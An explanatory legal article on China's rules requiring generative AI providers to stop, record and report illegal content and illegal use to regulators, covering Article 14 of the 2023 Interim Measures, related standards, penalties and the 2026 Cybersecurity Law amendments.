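# China's rules requiring generative AI providers to report illegal use to regulators

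## Reporting duties in Chinese internet law before 2023

Since 15 August 2023, Article 14 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services has required companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China to act on illegal content and illegal use that they discover, and to report both to the authorities. The duty is controversial because "illegal" in Chinese law covers political speech as well as fraud and obscenity, and because the article does not require anyone to publish what the companies report.

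Much of the reporting duty for generative AI providers was already old by 2023. Chinese websites have had to report banned material since 2000, and by January 2023 the duty also covered software that answers questions in conversation.

### The regulator and the force of its rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's lead regulator of online content. *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from Stanford's DigiChina project, describes its history. The State Council, China's cabinet, set up the CAC's predecessor in May 2011 to unify several agencies' work on managing online content and punishing websites. In 2014 the State Council gave the reorganised body authority to regulate online content and enforce the rules. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party cybersecurity commission, formerly a group, which Xi Jinping chairs. Since 2018 it has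 been a single institution under the Party's Central Committee, with one name for the state and another for the Party.

This double status affects what outsiders can learn about the reports companies send. DigiChina found that, as of August 2022, the CAC issued no annual report on open government information and its website had no channel for requesting documents. China's Supreme People's Court held in 2018 that information produced by Party organisations generally falls outside the disclosure regulations.

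The force of a Chinese legal text depends on who issued it, and the title is a poor guide. According to China Justice Observer, a legal information site, the Constitution ranks first, and laws passed by the national legislature rank above administrative regulations. The State Council makes administrative regulations under Article 72 of the *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023). Ministries and comparable agencies make departmental rules, which are binding but must comply with the laws and regulations above them. So the 2000 measures on internet information services, a State Council decree, outrank the 2023 Interim Measures, although both are called "measures". The order at the head of the Chinese text of the Interim Measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), 2023), carries the names of the CAC's director and six ministers or agency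 heads.

The CAC's power to make departmental rules was once open to some doubt. DigiChina noted that the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law refers to CAC "provisions" where departmental rules would normally appear. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) describes a March 2023 amendment that extends rule-making power to bodies "prescribed by national law", and gives the State Cryptography Administration as its example. Like the CAC, that administration is a Party body with a state name, so the wording seems to cover the CAC too. The question matters little in practice, because the CAC's content rules mostly rely on higher-ranking laws and regulations for penalties.

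Technical standards have even less force. Article 10 of the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (DigiChina, 2018) requires anyone running a network to meet the mandatory requirements of national standards, but it gives no such force to other technical texts. Those other texts can still matter a good deal. A February 2024 technical document, translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), supports the Interim Measures and gives officials a reference for judging a provider's safety. Providers that file their services with the regulator are expected to assess themselves against it.

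### What counts as illegal content

That document borrows its definition of "illegal and unhealthy information" from CAC rules on online content that took effect on 1 March 2020. The Chinese text, Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络信息内容生态治理规定* (2019), sets out eleven illegal types in Article 6. Some concern ordinary crime or private wrongs:

- obscenity, gambling, violence and instigation of crime
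- insult, defamation and invasion of privacy
- promotion of terrorism or extremism

Others reach political and religious speech:

- opposing the basic principles of the Constitution
- endangering national security, leaking state secrets, subverting state power or undermining national unity
- harming the nation's honour and interests
- distorting or denying the deeds of heroes and martyrs
- undermining state religious policy, or promoting cults and "feudal superstition"

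Incitement to ethnic hatred and rumours that disturb economic or social order could fall under either heading, depending on who applies them. The eleventh type is anything else that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. This includes fraud, which Article 6 does not name, because Article 46 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids publishing information related to fraud or to the sale of banned goods.

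Article 7 adds nine "unhealthy" types, a term also translated as "harmful", "negative" or "deleterious". Mok (2020), in *Provisions on Ecosystem Governance for Cyber Information and Content*, gives several in English, including exaggerated headlines, inappropriate comment on natural disasters, and gore. The others are hype about gossip and scandal, sexual innuendo, incitement to discriminate against groups or regions, vulgarity, material that might lead children into unsafe or antisocial behaviour, and a catch-all for other harm to the online environment. Platforms may not carry illegal material, but under Article 10 they should "prevent and resist" the spread of unhealthy material.

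The breadth of these lists drew criticism at once. Japan's Kyodo news agency reported from Beijing in December 2019 that tighter control of online speech was certain to follow, and that a wide range of content could bring punishment depending on how the Party and government interpreted the rules. *ネットワーク情報コンテンツ環境ガバナンス規定*, a Japanese commentary by 山本, quotes the dispatch and says the difference from Japan is that the Party and government judge content in China, while individuals do so in Japan. It adds that some people in Japan also want regulation of abusive speech online. Because the lists are so broad, a company has the same reporting obligation whether it finds a scam or a slur on a revolutionary martyr.

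### The duty from 2000 to January 2023

The State Council issued its measures on internet information services on 25 September 2000. Article 15, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Management Measures* (2000), bans nine types of content. The list is close to the 2020 list of eleven, which added separate entries for heroes and martyrs and for terrorism and extremism. Under Article 16, a provider that discovers content on its website that "clearly" belongs to one of the nine types must immediately stop transmitting it, preserve the relevant records and report it to "relevant State organs". The article does not name these organs, but Article 18 divides the supervision of content among authorities for news, publishing, education, health, public security and state security, among others, so the right recipient presumably depended on the material.

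Article 14 of the same measures separately required news, publishing and bulletin-board services to log what they carried, when, and at what internet address. (DigiChina's translation has "electronic advertising" instead of bulletin boards; CECC's *Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services*, a translation from a US government commission on China, has "BBS services".) Companies that connected people to the internet had to log each user's time online, account and telephone number. Both groups had to keep their logs for 60 days and hand them over when authorities lawfully asked. A provider that failed to comply with Article 16 faced an order to correct the failure and, in serious cases, the loss of its permit or the closure of its website.

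The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 June 2017, raised the duty to the rank of national law and widened it. Article 47 requires "network operators", which include network owners and managers as well as service providers, to manage the information that their users publish. When they discover material that laws or administrative regulations prohibit, they must stop its transmission, delete it or take similar measures, prevent its spread, save the relevant records and report to the "relevant competent departments". The 2000 text covered only material that was "clearly" prohibited, so a company could leave doubtful cases unreported. Article 47 omits that word, which gives a cautious company a reason to report more.

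Article 48 puts a parallel duty on app stores and services that send electronic information, but only when they "know" that a user has sent or supplied prohibited material or malicious software. Article 21 requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months, three times the period required in 2000. Under Article 24, operators must also obtain real identity information from people who use publishing or messaging services, so that a reported post can be traced to a person. Article 45 requires officials who receive such information to keep personal data and commercial secrets confidential. No article requires operators or officials to publish the reports.

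Article 68 punished operators that failed to stop prohibited material, delete it or keep records, with fines of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan if they refused to correct the failure or the case was serious. It did not mention failure to report under Article 47. However, the 2000 measures still penalised any breach of their own Article 16, and Article 68 did cover messaging services and app stores that neglected their duties under Article 48, including reporting. A translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the amended law, in force since January 2026, lists failure to report among the punishable acts.

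The 2020 content rules extended reporting duties to unhealthy information as well as illegal information. Article 10 requires platforms to act on both kinds, keep records and report to the competent departments. Read literally, this means they must report even a misleading headline. Article 34 adds measures against those who post illegal material, from warnings to account closure. Article 17 requires platforms to compile an annual report on their content work, but does not specify who receives it or whether the public may read it.

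Rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022. They govern systems that select, rank or generate what users see, and Article 2 includes "generative or synthetic" algorithms. The CAC, the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator issued them jointly. Under the second paragraph of Article 9 (DigiChina, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022), a provider that discovers illegal information must stop transmission, delete it or take similar steps, prevent its spread and preserve the relevant records. The provider must also report it to the cyberspace administration "and relevant departments". The older texts did not name the CAC and its local branches as recipients. Providers must handle unhealthy information under the procedure in the 2020 rules. Article 28 requires providers to keep network records according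 to law but sets no period of its own.

The last step before the Interim Measures was a set of rules on deep synthesis, the Chinese regulatory term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. The rules took effect on 10 January 2023, and China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) classes them as a departmental rule. Article 23 defines the technology to include question-and-answer dialogue. Article 10 of the Chinese text, Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), requires providers to review user inputs and system outputs, either by technical means or by hand. Providers must also maintain a database of features for identifying illegal and unhealthy information and keep the related network logs.

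Article 10 of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) requires a provider that discovers illegal or harmful information to deal with it according to law, save the records and promptly report to the cyberspace administration and the competent departments. AGORA's English text names the telecommunications department instead of the cyberspace administration, but the Chinese text names the cyberspace administration. The provider must also act against the user by issuing a warning, restricting functions, or suspending or closing the account. Under Article 11, a provider that discovers false information made or spread with deep synthesis tools must rebut it, record it and report it.

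All of these texts require the company to stop the material, keep a record and tell the authorities. None of the reporting articles sets a minimum level of harm, a deadline in hours or days, or a form for the report. A company that followed them literally would have to tell officials about every obscene picture it removed. The rules alone don't show how far companies did this.

### What a chatbot changes

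The older duties assume that one person posts material and a company carries it. Article 41 of the 2020 rules separates the content producer, who makes, copies or publishes material, from the platform, which provides the service that spreads it. A chatbot company seems to be both, because it provides the service and its own model composes the answers to users' questions. Removal is also less effective for chatbots than for websites, because deleting a banned post gets rid of that copy, while a chatbot that has produced a banned answer can produce it again for the next person who asks.

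The rules also differ in how they treat private communication. Article 16 of the 2000 measures covers information that websites disseminate, and Article 47 of the Cybersecurity Law covers information that users publish. A request typed into a chatbot is neither, since only the provider need see it. Article 48 of that law already covered some private communication through messaging services, but only where the service knew of the violation. The deep synthesis rules went further by requiring providers to review what users type. They also require providers to verify users' real identities, for instance by mobile number or identity card, so a provider may well be able to identify who made a private request.

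A user's request can also reveal a purpose that no list of banned content covers. Someone who asks for a polite message in the style of a bank may work in its customer service department or may be preparing a fraud, and the text could be the same either way. Article 6 of the deep synthesis rules prohibits using these services for illegal activities, but the reporting duty in Article 10 applies to illegal or unhealthy information.

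The rules for internet cafés are a closer precedent. Article 19 of the *Regulations on Administration of Business Premises for Internet Access Services* (China Daily, 2015) requires a café that discovers customers engaged in illegal activities to stop them at once and report to the culture department and the police. The duty covers what customers do, whether or not banned text appears on the screen. Article 14 of the Interim Measures similarly requires generative AI providers to report illegal use as well as illegal content.

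## What the 2023 Interim Measures require of providers

Article 14 has two paragraphs, one on illegal content and one on illegal use. The two often overlap, since a fraudster's request may well produce fraudulent text, but they require different things of the provider.

### The two duties in Article 14

The first paragraph applies when a provider discovers illegal content. Under the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as translated by China Law Translate, the provider must "promptly" take steps such as stopping generation, stopping transmission and removing the material. It must also correct the fault through measures "such as model optimization training" and report to the competent departments. The correction should keep removed material from reappearing. Because further training is only an example, a provider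 could presumably add a filter instead.

The second paragraph applies when a provider discovers that someone is using its service for illegal activities. The provider must act against the user "in accordance with laws and agreements", which include its own terms of service. It can warn the user, limit functions, or suspend or end the service. It must also save the relevant records and report the illegal use to regulators.

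*The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, does not count this second paragraph among such powers, because suspending one user leaves the service running for everyone else. The study describes the paragraph as permitting the provider to act, but the Chinese text uses 应当 ("shall"), so the provider must act but may choose the measure.

Only the second paragraph of Article 14 mentions records, but the Cybersecurity Law and the deep synthesis rules also require providers to keep records of illegal content. Unlike the deep synthesis rules, Article 14 does not cover content that is merely "unhealthy". The term "illegal activities" covers much more than crime. Article 21 of the Measures distinguishes crimes from violations of public security administration, which are minor offences that the police can punish themselves, but both are illegal.

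### What Article 14 leaves open

Article 14 requires providers to report to the "relevant competent departments" (有关主管部门) but does not name them. Sun and Zeng write in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that providers must report illegal content to the CAC, which is a reasonable guess given the CAC's role. Article 16 lists eight fields of government with a part in managing generative AI, including cyberspace, public security, education and broadcasting. A provider with evidence of fraud could plausibly report it to the CAC, the police or both.

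Article 14 also sets no deadline for reporting. In the Chinese text, "promptly" (及时) appears before the measures for stopping and removing content, but no expression of time appears before "report" in either paragraph. The deep synthesis rules do require a prompt report, so a chatbot company that waits for months would still be taking a risk. Article 14 does not specify a form for the report either, so a provider cannot tell from it whether it must name the user and attach the conversation or whether a monthly table of incidents would be enough.

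Article 14 sets no minimum level of harm for reporting, so one obscene picture and a plan for a bombing both require a report. It also does not specify how certain a provider must be that the use was illegal, although the evidence may range from an automated alert to a confession. Nor does it make clear whether an attempt to use the service for something illegal counts as illegal use if the model refuses the request.

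Lawyers and researchers disagree most about the word "discover" (发现). Read narrowly, it requires a provider to act on what it learns but not to search. No article of the Measures requires real-time monitoring tools, although *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025), a comparison of AI risk rules in four jurisdictions, describes them as doing so. Relying on the narrow reading would still be unsafe for a company, because the deep synthesis rules already require it to review inputs and outputs. Fang Yu, in the Global Times commentary *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, describes platform patrols and real-time monitoring as part of the process that the Cybersecurity Law established, and says the amendments in force since January 2026 increased legal liability for those patrols. Providers therefore have to monitor, but mostly because of rules other than Article 14.

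### How the April 2023 draft changed

The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It approved the final version at an internal meeting on 23 May and published it with six other agencies on 13 July. The draft, translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Chinese central government, 2023), was harsher on companies in most respects, but it did not require them to report illegal content or illegal use to anyone.

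| Matter | Draft of April 2023 | Final text of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months through further training or similar means | Stop and remove it promptly, and correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Misconduct by users | Suspend or end service, even for breaches of business ethics | Warn, restrict, suspend or end service, for illegal activities |
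| Report to authorities | No duty | Duty for illegal content and illegal use |
| Records of misuse | No duty | Duty to save them |
| Users' real identity | Provider must require it | No provision |
| Profiling users from their inputs | Banned | No express ban |
| Fines in the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

Comparisons of the draft and final Measures by two Chinese law firms show that the words about reporting appear only in the final text. Zhong Lun's table (2023) sets draft Articles 15 and 19 beside the final Article 14 and labels the change "adjustment and merger". Han Kun's marked-up comparison (2023) matches articles by number, so it shows all of Article 14 replacing an unrelated draft article on keeping the service stable.

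Draft Article 19 would have required providers to cut off users who engaged in online hype, malicious commenting, spam or improper marketing, or who wrote malicious software. The final text lets a provider respond to an illegal act with a warning and leave the user's account open, but the provider must also report the act to the authorities.

Most lawyers who wrote about the change in 2023 described it as a relaxation. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, a Han Kun commentary, wrote that the final text lightened the duties to monitor and handle illegal content, and welcomed the end of the disputed three-month deadline. They noted that draft Article 13 had required a provider to stop generation once it "discovered or learned of" offending material. Their reading is only partly convincing, because Article 14 of the final text still requires a provider to stop generation on discovery, and their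 commentary does not mention the new duty to report. Cai and Zhu (2023), in *Comparative analysis of the ‘Interim Administrative Provisions’*, do mention it, writing that a requirement to act promptly, make corrections and report to the competent authorities replaced the deadline.

It is unclear why the drafters added the duty. Sun and Zeng attribute several changes to comments from research institutes and companies, including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, but it is hard to see why a company would have asked for this one. The drafters may have been aligning the text with the reporting duty in the Cybersecurity Law. If so, the duty's absence from the draft would have made less difference in practice than the table suggests, at least for content.

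### Which companies the duty covers

Article 2 applies the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It excludes organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, although the draft had also covered research and development. A bank that runs a chatbot only for its own staff therefore has no duty under Article 14, even if an employee uses it illegally.

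The Measures can also apply to a foreign company if the mainland public can use its service. Article 20 lets the CAC have other bodies take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them. Duan, Cai and Jin add that a mainland company that builds a foreign model into its own public product must itself comply.

Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that provides services using generative AI technology, including through a programming interface that lets one company's software call another company's model. Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023), written by lawyers who advise companies on Chinese technology law, suggests that under this definition a model's developer and the business that offers it to consumers could both be providers. Both might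 then discover the same misuse, and the Measures do not specify which should report it.

It is now common for one company to run the model and another to deal with the user. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) counts 1,245 generative AI services that had completed filing under the Measures by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications or features that call a filed model directly had completed a separate registration. In each of these 955 cases, the company that deals with the user may see the account details, while the company that runs the model may see only the text.

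Article 9 makes providers responsible as "producers" of online information content, a term the 2020 content rules used for authors and publishers, as distinct from platforms. The draft had used a new and undefined term, "generated content producer". Sun and Zeng think the final wording is a little clearer but still find its scope uncertain, because the user's prompt triggers the output and the provider is less directly connected to it than an ordinary author is to their work. Article 9 also requires providers to fulfil "online information security obligations", which Sun and Zeng trace to the chapter of the Cybersecurity Law that contains that law's reporting duty. Providers therefore have that older reporting duty as well as the one in Article 14.

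### Whether the reports are confidential

The text of Article 14 does not make the reports secret. They are described as "confidential" because of other articles, and because the Measures do not require providers or the authorities that receive the reports to publish them. By contrast, Article 10 requires providers to disclose the intended users and uses of their services, and Article 15 requires them to publish how they handle complaints and how long a reply takes.

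Article 11 requires providers to protect users' inputs and usage records. Providers may not "illegally" give these to others or illegally keep records that identify a user. China Law Translate calls this a duty of "confidentiality", but the Chinese term (保护义务) means a duty of protection, which is less absolute. A report required by Article 14 is lawful, so Article 11 does not prevent a provider from sending it. Publishing the same conversation with the user's name attached would probably break Article 11. The draft had much the same effect, since it banned providers from giving inputs to others except where laws provided otherwise.

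On the government's side, Article 19 requires people who take part in security assessments and inspections to keep state secrets, commercial secrets, personal privacy and personal information confidential. It does not clearly cover an official who only reads a provider's report. The Cybersecurity Law also imposes a general secrecy duty on officials, but that duty concerns personal data and commercial secrets, so it is unlikely to cover a simple count of reports.

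The Measures do not stop a provider from announcing how many reports it sent in a year, as long as the announcement reveals no protected information. Providers also have no duty to tell users that they have been reported, though no rule expressly forbids it. The reports can fairly be called confidential, since no one has to publish them and the law protects some of their details, but Chinese law does not forbid all disclosure.

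### Penalties

Article 21 requires regulators to apply higher-ranking laws first, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. If those laws do not cover a violation, regulators may issue warnings, circulate criticism and order corrections. Regulators may suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. The final text omits the fines proposed in the draft, but regulators can still impose fines under the other laws.

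The duty to report was rather weak at first because, until 2026, the Cybersecurity Law's penalty for mishandling users' banned material did not cover failures to report. A provider that removed all the banned material but did not report it may have faced only a warning and an order to correct the failure, unless the harsher measures of 2000 applied.

The penalties also give providers a reason to report too much. A provider risks punishment for missing a case, but it does not obviously risk anything by reporting an innocent user in good faith, unless handing over the user's information was unlawful under Article 11 or the data protection law.

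### An invented example

Suppose a user asks a public chatbot for telephone scripts in which the caller poses as a pension official and asks elderly people for their bank details. The chatbot writes three. An hour later, an automated filter flags the conversation, and an employee who reads it concludes that the user is preparing a fraud.

If the scripts count as illegal content, the provider has discovered both illegal content and illegal use. It must stop the chatbot from producing more such scripts, remove the three if it can, and correct the model so that similar requests fail. It must also act against the user, save the relevant records and report to regulators. One letter could presumably cover both the scripts and the user, since Article 14 doesn't require separate reports.

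The provider decides much of the rest. It may warn the user or close the account, as far as the law and its terms of service allow. It must decide whether to report to the CAC, the police or both, how soon to do so, and whether to include the full conversation and the user's telephone number. It must also judge whether the user is a fraudster. The same request might come from a charity that teaches pensioners to recognise scams, and the Measures do not require the provider to ask the user before it reports. They contain no specific appeal against a suspension, although the user could try the complaint channel under Article 15 or complain to the authorities under Article 18.

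If the chatbot had refused the request, the provider would have no script to remove and no obvious fault to correct. It is unclear whether an attempt counts as illegal use, but a cautious company would probably report it, at least if the user kept trying.

The Measures do not require anyone to inform the public in any of these versions. The user will notice a warning or a closed account but may never learn of the report. If a pensioner's relative had complained to the provider, Article 15 would entitle the relative to hear the outcome of the complaint, but not to see what the provider sent to the authorities. The police might later announce an arrest, but the Measures do not require them to explain the provider's role.

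### The official case and the critics

The Cyberspace Administration of China justified the Measures on three grounds in a published Q&A. It said the Measures carry out instructions from Xi Jinping and the Party leadership to develop general-purpose AI while guarding against its risks. It also said they respond to problems that came with the technology, including false information, breaches of personal data rights and bias, and that they implement existing laws. It did not specifically justify the reporting duty. Its summary of Article 14 mentions reporting only for illegal use, although the article also requires providers to report illegal content. The omission may be only for brevity, but a company that relied on the summary would misunderstand its obligations.

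The law professor Li Aijun interprets the first paragraph of Article 14 more generously in the Global Times discussion *财经三人谈* (2023), comparing it to a "safe harbour", a rule that shields a company from liability if it does certain things. Li concludes that a provider stays within the law as long as it doesn't cross the line. This interpretation would give companies a good reason to report, but the text offers little support for it. Article 14 contains no promise of immunity, and Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a content producer whether or not it later deals with the illegal content.

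Several critics object to the vagueness. Inside Privacy finds that neither the Measures nor other Chinese regulations clearly define "illegal content", and suggests that some provisions are vague "potentially by design", to leave room for later guidance. Sun and Zeng also note that Article 14 doesn't define the phrase, but think it probably refers to the content prohibited by Article 4, which includes subversion, separatism, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Their reading gives providers a list to work from, though terms such as "harming the nation's image" are still open to very broad interpretation. In the regulator's defence, Article 16 instructs departments to write more detailed rules for particular kinds of service, and an interim text for a new technology could hardly settle everything.

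Other critics doubt that the Measures protect the public. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that they offer little protection and that their more important function is to help the AI industry by conveying information and coordinating those involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the duties serve the state's control of content and that an individual's recourse is "thin". The second view seems more accurate for Article 14. A report about a pension fraud could protect people if the police act on it in time, but the article also requires a report on a user who asks for a leaflet that officials would call subversive. That user has no right under the Measures to see the report or correct it.

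## Standards, new rules and enforcement from 2024 to 2026

Article 14 does not explain how a provider should look for illegal content or illegal use. Since 2024, two technical texts have provided much of that guidance. They deal mainly with monitoring what users type and cutting off those who persist in misuse, and neither requires providers to report users to the authorities.

### Monitoring and suspending users

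China's national committee on cybersecurity standards issued a technical document in February 2024. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, SenseTime and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. According to CSET's translation, providers must check what users enter in every conversation, using keyword lists, classification models (software that sorts text into categories) and other means. Providers must take measures such as suspending service if a user enters illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in one day, or is obviously trying to make the model produce such material.

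These numbers trigger suspension and are a poor guide to reporting. The count includes "unhealthy" input, which Article 14 does not cover, so someone who asks three times in a row for jokes about people from a particular province could lose access without doing anything reportable. But a single request for help with a fraud may require a report under Article 14, even if the user is far below the limit for suspension.

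The document also requires providers to test the model's output. Providers need a bank of test questions covering 31 risks, from incitement to subvert the state to copyright infringement. They must put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by blocking every political topic.

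A model can therefore pass while giving risky answers to one in ten test questions. The test applies to the model's raw output, and the provider's filters may catch some of those answers. But Article 14 has no 10% allowance, so a provider whose model passed would still have to report any illegal answer it later discovered.

The document requires providers to have "monitoring personnel" in numbers appropriate to the scale of the service, but it gives no ratio. Their duties include following national policy and analysing complaints from outside. The provider must use what they find to improve the quality and safety of the output.

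The later text, national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the companies that helped draft it from the 2024 document. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) shows that the standard keeps the duties to detect illegal input and employ monitoring staff but drops the rule of three and five. Each provider now sets its own limits for suspending users and must announce them, but users cannot learn what will lead to a report.

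The standard also covers models that run on a user's phone or computer. The provider must build in a security module that checks output against keyword lists and keeps safety logs. The system must support uploading those logs when the device connects to the internet, or exporting them on the device. A provider that received the logs could discover illegal use that happened offline.

Neither text binds providers by itself (the "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard), but both matter when providers file their services. Under the 2024 document, a provider filing a service should mark each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and submit the results. It may use a different method if it can prove that the method is equally safe. Provisions with "shall", such as the suspension rule, count towards the overall result, but those with "should", such as the recommended minimum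 of 10,000 entries in the keyword library, do not.

Under the assessment methods in an appendix to the 2025 standard, an assessor interviews the monitoring staff and checks that the provider has a way to detect illegal input and has published its suspension rules. The checks on how a provider deals with its users do not cover whether it has ever reported anyone. In its introduction, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures in an industry with fierce competition and frequent new models. This doubt seems more justified for training data, which outsiders cannot easily inspect, than for suspension, which an official can test by typing banned requests into a chatbot.

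### The separate regime for cybersecurity incidents

Chinese regulators have written a much more exact reporting duty for cybersecurity incidents. The CAC's measures on these incidents, issued in September 2025, took effect on 1 November. According to Inside Privacy, they consolidate requirements previously scattered across several laws and regulations.

In its official Q&A, the Cyberspace Administration of China defines an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and negatively affects the country, society or the economy. The cause may be an attack, a human act, a technical fault or a natural disaster. The measures cover anyone who builds or runs a network in mainland China or provides services through one, including chatbot companies.

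There are four levels of severity, and operators must report incidents at the top three. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) reproduces the grading guide. An incident reaches the lowest reportable level, "relatively large", if it meets any of several conditions, including these:

- a leak of more than one million people's personal information
- direct economic losses of more than 5 million yuan
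- an interruption of more than ten minutes to an entire piece of critical information infrastructure, meaning networks on which essential services depend
- an attack that alters a website or platform so that it spreads illegal or harmful material, if the material stays on the home page for more than 30 minutes or receives more than 10,000 views

The deadline and the recipient depend on the operator.

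| Who reports | First recipient | Deadline | Next step for the two gravest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical information infrastructure | The department that protects the infrastructure, and the police | 1 hour | That department tells the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| Central Party and government bodies | Their own cyberspace office | 2 hours | That office tells the CAC within 1 hour |
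| All other operators | The provincial cyberspace administration | 4 hours | The provincial office tells the CAC within 1 hour |

Operators must also report suspected crimes to the police. Under China Law Library's text of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an operator that cannot yet determine the cause of an incident may first report only the affected system, the time and place, the impact and the steps taken so far. It must send a full review within 30 days of resolving the incident. Operators face heavier penalties if late, missing or false reports lead to serious harm, but may receive a lighter penalty or none if they took reasonable precautions and reported on time.

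Illegal use of a chatbot is not always an incident, because an incident harms the network and a user can break the law while the chatbot works normally. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write telephone scripts, the provider must report it under Article 14, but not as an incident. If hackers steal the account details of two million users, the provider must report an incident within four hours, even though no user has misused the model. Both duties could apply if an attacker altered a chatbot so that it gave banned answers to more than 10,000 people.

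The rules are less clear about a faulty update that has the same effect without any attack. The grading guide's item on illegal content requires an attack. But the definition of an incident includes software defects, and the guide has a catch-all for other serious threats, so a cautious provider would probably report twice.

The public also learns more about cybersecurity incidents than about illegal use of generative AI. Under Article 44 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, an operator that leaks personal information must promptly inform users as well as the authorities. Article 57 requires the prompt release of warnings that concern the public when an incident occurs. Article 14 of the Interim Measures has no equivalent of either rule, and it lacks the thresholds, deadlines and list of contents in the incident measures. Some of these differences may exist because it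 is easier to count stolen records than to judge what a user intends to do with a piece of text, but that wouldn't explain the lack of a deadline or a named recipient.

### The Cybersecurity Law since January 2026

The amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 were the first changes to the Cybersecurity Law since its enactment, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), and they include a new Article 20 on AI. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* translates the amendments and the legislature's reasons for them. Members of the legislature's standing committee, local authorities and members of the public had asked for the law to respond to the rapid development of AI. Article 20 commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and to strengthening ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It places no duty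 on providers. Inside Privacy notes that the article contains no detailed policies or means of implementation, and expects more specific rules to follow.

The changes to the penalties matter more for reporting. The duty to report banned material that users publish has moved from Article 47 to Article 49 and has hardly changed, but the new Article 69 raises the fines, including those for failure to report. The table compares DigiChina's *Translation* of the original law with CSET's translation of the amended one.

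| Penalty for mishandling banned material | Original law | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to report is among the listed acts | No | Yes |
| Fine for a first, ordinary violation | None | Optional, 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
| Fine for a serious case or refusal to correct | 100,000 to 500,000 yuan | 500,000 to 2 million yuan |
| Fine for exceptionally severe consequences | No separate level | 2 million to 10 million yuan |
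| Fine for the individuals responsible | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, or up to 1 million in the gravest cases |

Regulators can now fine a company for a first violation, without waiting for it to refuse an order. The lowest range of fines is also well above the 10,000 to 50,000 yuan for neglecting the law's duties on cybersecurity incidents, so the law punishes banned speech more severely than a breakdown in network security, at least at this first level.

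The two English translations may differ on whether a single failure is enough for a penalty. CSET lists the failures with "or", so a company that deleted banned material but did not report it would be liable. Geopolitechs joins them with "and", which might suggest that a company is liable only if it fails at everything. CSET's reading is more plausible because the old article punished each failure separately, and it would be odd for an amendment meant to toughen the penalties to excuse a company that had kept its records but done nothing else.

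The new fines may not cover everything that Article 14 requires providers to report, because Article 49 is about information that users publish, and a private request to a chatbot is not published. If a user posts a chatbot's fraudulent text on a social network, the network clearly risks a fine for not reporting it. If the user only drafts the text in private and the chatbot provider fails to report it, a regulator could argue that the provider's general duties as a content producer bring it within Article 49. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider may still face only the milder penalties in the Interim Measures.

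The new Article 73 applies China's general rules on reducing or waiving administrative penalties, so a company that corrected a missed report may have grounds for leniency. Article 70, which repeats an older provision, requires violations of the law to be entered in credit records and made public in accordance with other laws and regulations. A penalty for failing to report could therefore become public, even though the reports do not.

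### AI companions

Rules on AI companions take a different approach to users in danger. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) confirms that they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and tools that answer factual questions, so an ordinary chatbot may fall outside them.

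Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the providers' duties. Providers must keep network logs and promptly identify risks to their users. If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must produce calming content and encourage the person to seek help. If the provider detects a threat to life, such as suicidal intent, or a risk of major financial loss, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The service agreement requires users to provide these contact details in advance.

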